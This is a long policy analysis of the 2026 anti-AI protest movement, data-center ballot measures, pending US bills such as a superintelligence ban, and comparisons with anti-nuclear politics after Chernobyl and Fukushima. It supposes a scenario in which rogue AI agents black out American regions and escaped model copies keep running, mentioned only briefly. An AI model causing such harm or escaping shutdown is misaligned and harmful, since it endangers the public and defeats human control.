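| Unions and artists | Protect jobs and creative work | Large existing memberships | Strikes, contracts, lawsuits |
| Religious and conservative critics | Protect families, work and human dignity | Churches and media audiences | Letters, broadcasts, lobbying |

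### Sign-ups and crowds

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, even though average opinion in the polls barely moved. Those 681 people were spread across 17 countries, an average of 40 per country. There seem to be no public figures on how many were still active a month later. If one in ten stayed, that week would have added about 68 lasting volunteers. With the same retention, six months of 100 sign-ups a week would add about 260, so sustaining that pace would matter more than the one-week surge.

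Some people did more than fill in a form. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the Guardian that many existing volunteers had decided to give it much more of their time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who had put her astrophysics degree on hold and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon's warning. Someone so committed can do the work of dozens of casual recruits, but few people can afford to stop studying or working.

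Protest turnout is less encouraging. About 400 people joined Stop the AI Race's march in San Francisco on July 11, up from nearly 200 in March by Trazzi's count. That march, the group's largest in the city, came five days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and so before either of the summer's big warnings. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters on September 17, nine days after Coxon's resignation, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. That rally was on a Thursday morning outside a business conference, so it is a poor comparison with a Saturday march. A better comparison is Saturday, November 14, when Trazzi's group gathered outside OpenAI again and about 150 people came, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for that campaign, so some supporters may have gone to one elsewhere.

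London's turnout figures look steadier. The joint PauseAI and Pull the Plug march on February 28 drew about 300 people at its peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest there the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen. In November, hundreds marched again with PauseAI's British branch, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The November turnout shows that the group kept its base, but not that it grew sevenfold to match the sign-ups.

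Irreplaceable, a newer organization that launched on August 28, called the widest protest so far, a national walkout on October 20 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24, reports protests in more than 50 cities, though the number of cities is weak evidence of total turnout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The president of the state teachers' union spoke in Boston, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). One large union has far more members than all the specialist AI protest groups combined, but most of its members joined for reasons unrelated to AI.

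The American movement against nuclear power was much larger before Three Mile Island than the anti-AI movement is now. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and a legal rally there the next year drew perhaps 20,000. West Germans had occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and tens of thousands marched against reactors in both West Germany and France in 1977. The 65,000 people who marched in Washington six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident joined a movement that already had trained activists, national organizations and years of argument behind it. The largest anti-AI protests in a single city have been about one fiftieth the size of the Seabrook rally. The local data-center groups may be more comparable to the early anti-nuclear movement, which also grew out of disputes over particular sites.

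### What the groups disagree about

At the February march in London, Fournes told the crowd that they had come with different concerns but had all concluded that AI should slow down. The speakers who followed him talked about extinction, jobs, corporate power and children. Illustrators complained that companies had copied their work, and many people mentioned data centers and water. Lurken told Transformer that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms both had good points, and that the two concerns didn't have to exclude each other.

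That works well enough for a march, but the groups still choose which danger to put first. The marchers who spoke to reporters in November talked mostly about superintelligence and extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an invitation to a march planned for December 5, mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, but not extinction. A person who fears extinction might accept new data centers if governments kept the most dangerous models off them, while her neighbour might accept dangerous research as long as it happened in another county. Both could march against a data center near their homes, but they would probably disagree about what to ask for after scenario A.

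"Freeze" is a useful slogan partly because people can decide for themselves what it means. In Boston, organizers wanted to halt AI development until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight. In Colorado, the organizer of the Denver walkout wanted a statewide moratorium and strict limits on data centers, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the 1982 march in New York, where a million people called for a nuclear freeze. But that freeze had a fairly precise meaning, which was that the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze on AI could mean no new data centers, no larger models or no new products, so an official who wanted to calm the public could offer whichever was easiest.

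Activists openly quarrel over tactics. In October, four Pull the Plug members disrupted a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, shouting and unfurling a banner, and posted a video of the protest. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, said she wanted to show people they were not powerless. An earlier outburst by another member at an AI conference had received 153,000 likes on Instagram, far more attention than most marches get. Fournes called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicted that AI companies would use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. In August, a protester who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters apparently became the first anti-AI activist to go to jail for direct action.

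Research only partly supports Fournes. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that when one part of a movement used radical tactics, people became more supportive of its moderate groups, which looked reasonable by comparison. This effect depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune (2026) that they are easy to conflate. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April, PauseAI had to explain publicly that it condemned all violence. The anti-nuclear movement had the same trouble when the alliance that organized the Seabrook protests split over whether to hold legal rallies or cut through the fence. The alliance was already weaker by the time the Three Mile Island accident gave it millions of potential supporters.

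The groups also quarrel over matters other than strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, written by a blogger who sides with the international organization, reports that PauseAI Global and PauseAI's American branch recently split on bad terms. American newcomers now have to choose between joining the American branch and waiting for PauseAI Global to expand.

### Who pays, and the charge of manufactured panic

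Pull the Plug has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Public First Action, a political group that wants AI safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic, which barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the group also passed at least $5.5 million from other, unnamed donors to groups that spend on elections. The donors may be sincere, since people who work on AI have more reason than most to think about its dangers and more money to spend on preventing them. But a supporter who joined to fight the power of technology companies might leave on discovering that the industry was funding the group.

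Much more of this money may be coming. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to spend on politics once their employers go public. He worries that too much money flowing visibly through a few organizations would provoke its own backlash. El Badil reports that Anthropic went public on November 19 at a value of up to two trillion dollars, and that about thirty people protested in New York that day and roughly three times as many in San Francisco. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would lose money if the movement succeeded, though some would surely accept that.

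Critics go further and call the movement itself artificial. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), published on a conservative website, mocked a small march outside OpenAI and Anthropic that September. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the Irreplaceable campaign was offering organizers $2,000 a week and did not name its donors. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, which receives money from effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that has long worried about AI. Protos quotes a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, which means paying for a movement that looks spontaneous.

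Irreplaceable answers the charge of panic mainly by quoting employees and chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI on its website about the dangers of their own technology. The quotes show that the group didn't invent the fear, but not that the fear is justified. Polls are a better defence against the charge of astroturfing, since most Americans already wanted AI to slow down before Irreplaceable existed. Paid organizers are also normal in unions and election campaigns. The group's secrecy about its donors is harder to defend, because it says the public should control AI.

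The protest groups themselves say they have too little money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots work arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency and potential. Gates founded one of the groups and is asking for donations, so this isn't a neutral judgement. But it fits PauseAI's finances. A commenter on its fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, pointed out that the group had money only until October. Crowds of 150 also suggest that any rich donors trying to buy a mass movement have spent too little or spent it badly.

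### What scenario A would find in place

If AI agents had blacked out several American regions in late 2026, the 833 data-center groups would have had roughly 8,000 to 17,000 regular members who already knew how to run a meeting, read a planning document and question an official. This estimate assumes 10 to 20 regular members per group, which is a guess. Most would have known more about water and electricity prices than about rogue agents. Probably a few thousand people at most had campaigned specifically on frontier AI.

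Coxon's resignation raised PauseAI's weekly sign-ups to about seven times their previous rate, and nearly fourteen times their rate before the Hugging Face break-in. If a disaster increased crowds by the same factors, San Francisco's march would grow from 400 people to between about 2,700 and 5,400. The crowd could be much larger, because hundreds of deaths would motivate people more than a resignation did. It could also be smaller, because filling in a form is easier than marching and the September surge in sign-ups did not produce larger crowds. A march as big as the one after Three Mile Island would need the unions, churches and climate groups to bring their own members.

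The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, is trying to reach that size by collecting pledges for a march on Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up. This condition removes one reason for staying at home, the fear of being one of only a few dozen marchers. A disaster could fill such a list in days, although some signers would not turn up.

People without power would have the strongest grievance, but they would be the hardest to reach at first because they could not use their phones or sign up online. Protest would probably start in cities that still had electricity. In regions without power, unions, churches and neighbourhood groups could still meet in person, which would give them an advantage over campaigns that recruit through social media.

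Countries also differ in how much anti-AI organizing already exists. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* reports that Croatia had not yet had an organized protest against AI. A blackout there could still produce a movement, as the accident did in Middletown, but Croatians would have no equivalent of the older activists in Harrisburg and would have to get advice from PauseAI online.

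## How demands to ban AI could become law

Only legislators, judges or officials with the right powers can impose a ban that the public demands. The political scientist John Kingdon developed a well-known account of how demands become policy, and The Option Space, an online newsletter, applies it to AI. In Kingdon's account, three conditions have to hold at once: people in power recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because the public mood has changed or new leaders have taken office. Together these conditions open a "policy window", which is usually short, and someone has to connect the three before it closes. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are often legislators or campaigners who have promoted the same proposal for years.

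A disaster can build political support for a new law, but drafting a good one takes months, so legislators who want to act while voters are angry usually choose from existing proposals. The sponsors of every existing bill therefore have a reason to present it as the right response. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of the surveillance powers in it for years.

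The proposal that becomes law may address only part of the disaster. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on two binding conventions. One obliges countries to warn others about a radioactive release, and the other arranges help after one. The International Atomic Energy Agency made this possible because the Soviet Union was already a member, its staff included nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and it had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident. The conventions addressed the Soviet cover-up well, but neither required anyone to fix the type of reactor that had exploded.

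The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 created a small opportunity for AI legislation. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that month that the window to act before the midterm elections was already "essentially shut". The elections then improved the prospects for regulation by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

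### What is on the shelf

The American bills in this table lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | Text and sponsors | Status at the end of 2026 | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Introduced in September 2026 | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced AI development until a new agency has rules |
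| Conditional pause | No bill; a demand by Stop the AI Race | Some company heads sympathetic | Training of stronger models, if every leading developer agrees |
| International treaty | Draft by researchers at MIRI | A proposal, with no negotiations on it | Training runs above an agreed size |
| Licensing of large training runs | Nearest bill: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Sent to committee in September 2025 | No training run, but developers must submit large models for testing |
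| Strict liability | Nearest bills: AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) and CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Proposed | Nothing directly; harm becomes more expensive for developers |
| Data-center moratorium | Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez) | Introduced in March and June 2026 | Construction and upgrading, but not sites already running |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is the most drastic. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

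The bill's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence, which its sponsors have described in different ways. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as a system that exceeds humans across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further criteria, such as the ability to enter secured computers without authorization. If that ability alone were enough, the bill would prohibit the models behind the July break-in.

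No bill requires the leading developers to pause together. The idea appears mainly in protesters' demands and in remarks by chief executives such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. A pause would leave current models in use. The treaty drafted at MIRI would go further by having a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to detect violations.

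A true licensing law would forbid companies from starting a large training run without permission. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead create a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold reported by Congress Docket. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. The two bills in the table move towards strict liability by letting victims sue over hacking by AI agents. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so strict liability might not deter it from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster.

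The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would ban building or upgrading sites that develop or run AI models at scale. The ban would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release, protecting workers, and preventing new data centers from raising electricity bills. The bill would also stop U.S. exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

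Two lesser-known bills may matter more after a disaster. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 cosponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. These bills have a better chance of passing, probably because neither is a general ban.

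### The November ballot measures

Unlike the other proposals, limits on data centers have already been approved by voters. On November 3, 2026, Americans passed more than 30 local restrictions, according to early counts. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later counted 41 measures in ten states and found that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful restrictions. These counts probably didn't all include the same things. For example, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centers, which could reasonably count as four restrictions, one or none.

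Ohio passed 21 of the restrictions, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. They ranged from bans to zoning rules. Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright with more than three quarters of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Trenton banned only those above 25 megawatts. Piqua voters approved a ban and removed three city commissioners who had supported a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, while measures elsewhere only paused construction for 180 days or required public approval. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require hearings on large industrial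 projects.

These votes will stop fewer data centers than the margins suggest, because state laws often protect projects that already have approval. Most permitted projects in Ohio will probably go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. By mid-November it had roughly 150,000 of the more than 459,000 signatures it will probably need, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

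Senator Sanders responded to the election results by calling for an immediate national moratorium on data centers, UA.News reports in *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Two weeks after the election, several leading and incoming House Democrats made a similar call, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Cato objects that a national ban would harm innovation and intrude on land-use decisions that should be left to local communities, including decisions to reject a data center.

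The local results are weak evidence of support for a national ban, because someone can vote to keep data centers out of Urbana and not mind one in Arizona. But some opposition extends beyond people's own communities. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their own communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and power caps on the largest ones. Wider limits were therefore about as popular as local ones, though a power cap is much less restrictive than a national halt.

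### Scenario A, from the first week to the first year

Suppose AI agents cause the blackout in scenario A in February 2027. In the first week, the American government would concentrate on restoring power and stopping the agents. Once the president declares a grid emergency, the energy secretary can give orders to the companies that run the grid. Officials have no equally clear power over an AI developer. The main law on economic emergencies applies only to threats that come substantially from abroad, which would be hard to show if the agents belonged to an American company. The developer would probably switch off its agents without an order, but its rivals might keep similar ones running.

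Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission would normally have to evaluate the model or question the company first, which might take weeks. The power covers only the European market, so an American company could withdraw its model from Europe and continue training the next one in Texas.

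Hearings and stopgap orders would dominate the next few months. In the United States, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of a new bipartisan House caucus on AI plan to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on a response. Governors could act sooner than Congress. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The incoming governor of Texas had already promised to halt new projects, and a blackout would give her a reason to do so immediately. In Europe, national governments can adopt emergency economic measures without a vote in the European Parliament, and they did so within about three weeks during the energy crisis of 2022.

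New statutes would come later. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Congress could attach such a bill to the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes. Members tried to do this with chip export controls that same month. The EU would probably amend its existing law, because a new one could take years. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

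Lawsuits would begin within days and continue longer than any other response. Families and businesses would sue the developer and the grid operators, and AI companies would challenge any order that stopped their work. By February 2028, the most likely result in the United States would be a law on testing, reporting and emergency shutdowns, along with several state moratoriums on data centers. A permanent ban on superintelligence would still be unlikely, but much more likely than before the blackout.

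### Where a ban could fail

The president could veto a ban. Donald Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry, and his term runs until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so even a united party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The party wouldn't be united, because Democratic Senator John Fetterman had already dismissed the data-center bill as "China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Milder measures can attract two-thirds majorities. On November 9, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that would protect households from data centers' electricity costs.

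Courts would be more likely to block an executive order than a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him that power. A temporary halt to construction would have a better chance in court. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. It is harder to predict how courts would rule on a ban on training models, since companies could argue that writing software is protected speech.

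Rivalry with China is the most common argument against stopping, because a country that stops alone may lose the race. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a joint moratorium can serve both countries' interests. In a simplified version of their model, two equally capable countries value winning safely at 1 and losing at 0. Racing has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe (the paper's figure), and pausing has none. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then sure to get there first, its expected payoff is 0.85 minus 0.15 times how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale. Breaking the pause is therefore worse than keeping it if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

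That condition seems easy to meet if the catastrophe could be human extinction. But a country that expects its rival to race anyway may still prefer to race, so both need some way to check on each other. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Scenario A would probably make American leaders more afraid of a catastrophe. Chinese leaders might be equally alarmed, or might conclude that an American company had been careless.

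A ban could also fail because of how it defines superintelligence. A broad definition would outlaw products that millions of people use and quickly create opponents, while a narrow one might apply only once the dangerous system already existed. A threshold based on computing power is easier to enforce, but as developers improve their methods, they can build more capable systems with the same amount of computing.

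The industry can afford to fight over all of this. Leading the Future, a political group that supports the industry, started with more than $100 million, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Its spending achieved little in the November election, but lobbyists may do better negotiating a bill's wording, which few voters follow. OpenAI was also planning a publicity campaign that would rename data centers "AI compute campuses". The industry has serious arguments too, such as the claim by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, that a ban would sacrifice medical advances and savings for families. But the industry isn't united, as several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly support the Sanders-Casar bill.

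A ban could also stall in Congress without being voted down. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that in early December there was still no consensus on the core ideas for a federal law. Members of Congress disagreed about whether it should override state laws, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work. A blackout would press members to settle these disputes, but they would probably do so by choosing whichever bill divided them least.

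### Stopping buildings when the harm came from models

The agents in scenario A would have run in existing data centers. A moratorium on construction would not affect those buildings, the models in them or any escaped copies. It could easily pass anyway, because its text is already written and it has local groups in almost every state, sympathetic governors and a record of winning votes. Most of those supporters joined over water and electricity bills, and after the blackout they could truthfully say they had warned people about AI companies.

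The moratorium could even help the companies responsible. National Law Review notes that limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable, since their owners face less competition. Developers could also build abroad, and Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Sanders's bill might also delay useful repairs, because it prohibits "upgrading" data centers and makes no exception for safety. A company that wanted to install better emergency cut-offs might have to ask a court whether the bill allows it.

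The strongest argument for the moratorium is that more powerful models and larger numbers of agents need more chips and electricity. If computing capacity would otherwise double in a year, a one-year halt would leave the country with half the capacity it would have had. Local opposition already blocks or delays many projects. Sanders's bill would do more because it would also stop companies from putting newer chips into old buildings and restrict exports to countries without similar laws.

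The moratorium would also give the industry a reason to accept better rules. Construction could resume only after Congress required federal review of AI products before release, which is much closer to what scenario A would call for. Companies that usually lobby against such reviews would lose money every month until Congress required them. The plan could fail if Congress ended the moratorium early under pressure from those companies, or kept it going for years because nobody could agree on the review. A local ban without that condition would give the industry no reason to accept federal rules, and the models that caused the blackout could keep running in other counties.

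## How technology disasters change parties and elections

Legislators who vote on bans and moratoriums will be thinking about the next election. After a technology disaster, a new party may win seats by opposing the technology, an existing party may adopt the same position, or voters may stay angry but choose a government for other reasons. The first two happened in Germany, and the third happened in Japan less than two years after Fukushima.

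### What decides between the three

Electoral rules largely determine whether a new party can get started. Under proportional representation, a party that reaches a minimum share of the vote gets roughly the same share of seats. That minimum is 5% in Germany but about 0.7% in the Netherlands, where the Party for the Animals entered parliament in 2006 with 1.8% of the vote. Where each district elects only the candidate with the most votes, a party whose supporters are spread across the country may win no seats. The British Greens got about 15% of the vote in the 1989 European election but no seats. Voters who foresee this often desert small parties, so an American movement usually does better by winning over one of the two large parties.

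An issue's salience determines whether it affects votes. A salient issue helps one party more than others if that party "owns" it, meaning voters think that party would handle it best. John Petrocik (1996) argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* that candidates gain more by getting voters to think about issues their party already owns than by changing voters' minds. A disaster draws voters' attention to an issue without any campaign spending, but no party automatically gains if none owns the issue.

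*Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid 2005) describes three ways an established party can respond to a new rival. It can ignore the rival's issue, which suggests to voters that the issue doesn't matter. It can adopt the rival's position and win back voters. Or it can oppose the rival, which draws more attention to the issue and strengthens the rival's claim to it. After a disaster, established parties can hardly ignore the issue.

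### The German Greens

West Germany's Greens became a national party in 1980, after years of local campaigns against reactors, and won 1.5% of the vote that year. In March 1983, three years before Chernobyl, they won 5.6% and 27 seats. Acid rain and plans to deploy new American nuclear missiles probably helped them more than any accident. In January 1987, nine months after Chernobyl, they won 8.3% and 42 seats.

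Chernobyl may not fully explain the West German Greens' rise of 2.7 points in the 1987 federal election, because they had already won 8.2% in the 1984 European election. Small parties often do better in European elections, where voters aren't choosing a government, so the accident may have helped the Greens keep those voters in the federal election. In Lower Saxony, which voted seven weeks after the accident, the Greens' share rose only from 6.5% to 7.1%, while the Social Democrats, who were turning against nuclear power, gained more than five points. In 1990, when reunification dominated the campaign, the western Greens fell below 5% and lost all their seats.

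Fukushima happened in a year with several state elections, which allows a rough comparison.

| State | Date in 2011 | Greens at previous election | Greens in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | February 20, before the accident | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Saxony-Anhalt | March 20 | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | March 27 | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Baden-Württemberg | March 27 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Bremen | May 22 | 16.5% | 22.5% |

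The Greens gained much more in the state elections after the Fukushima accident than in the one before it, and Goebel and colleagues (2015) found in household surveys that the accident made Germans significantly more worried about the environment. But these gains are measured from elections three to five years earlier, and the Greens' national support had roughly doubled during 2010. In Baden-Württemberg, they had also benefited from a bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart. Polls there in early March, just before the accident, put them at around 20%, so the accident may have added only about four of the 12.5 points they gained.

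Those few points were probably enough to change the government. The Greens and Social Democrats together won 47.3%, against 44.3% for the governing Christian Democrats and their liberal partners. The Christian Democrats lost a state they had led for 58 years, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green head of a German state government. A small effect on votes can therefore change who governs if the parties are already close.

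Chancellor Angela Merkel had suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes two weeks before that election. Her economics minister reportedly told industrialists that the decision had to do with the coming elections, and most Germans polled thought it was a tactic. Her party still lost power in Baden-Württemberg, but permanently adopting the Greens' position on nuclear power seems to have worked better. In the federal election of September 2013, Merkel's party and its Bavarian ally won 41.5%, while the Greens won 8.4%, less than in 2009. The Greens had also campaigned on higher taxes and a weekly meat-free day in canteens, so losing their best issue explains only part of that result.

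### Japan's election of December 2012

In the spring of 2012, Pew found that 70% of Japanese people wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The Liberal Democratic Party had built up the nuclear industry over decades in government and was the large party most supportive of it. That December, it won 294 of 480 seats, including four of the five districts in Fukushima prefecture.

The LDP won the 2012 election with little gain in popularity. Its share of the party-list vote was 27.6%, up from 26.7% in 2009, when it lost heavily, and turnout fell by ten points. But it won 237 of the 300 single-member districts with 43% of the district vote. Ethan Scheiner, Daniel Smith and Michael Thies (2013), in *The 2012 Election Results*, describe this as winning by default, because the other parties split the remaining vote among too many candidates.

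Voters who wanted less nuclear power had several parties to choose from. The governing Democratic Party had promised to end nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, although it had restarted two reactors that summer. Yukiko Kada, the governor of Shiga prefecture, founded the Tomorrow Party less than three weeks before the vote. The party wanted to end nuclear power within about ten years. It absorbed the followers of Ichiro Ozawa, a veteran politician whom many voters distrusted, and fell from 61 seats to nine. It won 5.7% of the list vote, almost the same share that gave the German Greens 27 seats in 1983.

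In polls, far more voters also named the economy than nuclear power as the most important issue, and many people wanted to punish the Democrats for raising the sales tax. The LDP promised to decide on reactor restarts within three years, so a vote for it did not feel like a vote for reactors. The Democrats had also been in office during the accident, and anger over how they handled it helped the LDP, even though the LDP was more responsible for the reactors being there.

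### The American midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) calls their majority the biggest in half a century. Several of the most surprising winners had campaigned against data centers.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after promising to halt data-center construction. Abbott had said the year before that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but later announced that the state would stop issuing permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a campaign group found the state was still issuing some permits. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Like Merkel, Abbott adopted his opponents' position shortly before an election and lost anyway. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety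 group, thought an earlier and firmer change would have helped Abbott, but found it hard to say that it would have won him the election.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted, whom he accused of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop data centers from raising household electricity costs, but it did not pass, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

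Graham's defeat was also the worst general-election result for the AI industry's super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two committees linked to the pro-industry network Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

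Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and the rival network Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a friendlier nominee.

Technology executives and investors gave far more than this as individuals. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors have other interests besides AI, so their candidates' losses don't reflect only voters' views on AI. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost,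 including some backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertisements.

### Whether AI decided any races

The main evidence that AI and data centers influenced the congressional elections is an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies partly on this figure. Polls that made voters choose between issues got very different results.

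| Poll | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll (Nazzaro and Frazin) | How much did this affect your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major factor |
| NBC, October (Reason) | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |
| New York Times/Siena, October (Cato Institute) | Which issue matters most in your vote for Congress? | Under 1% AI and data centers |
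| Gallup (Cato Institute) | How important are these 11 issues? | AI and data centers 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Navigator (Xu and colleagues) | Which five issues matter most in your vote? | 60% inflation and the cost of living, the top answer |

Both kinds of result can be right, because a voter can sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote as she would have without it. Respondents to the exit poll could call every issue a major factor, and many apparently did, since AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls. The share who called AI a major factor was also similar in states with very different campaigns. It was 57% in Texas and 55% in Ohio, where data centers featured heavily, and 53% in Mississippi.

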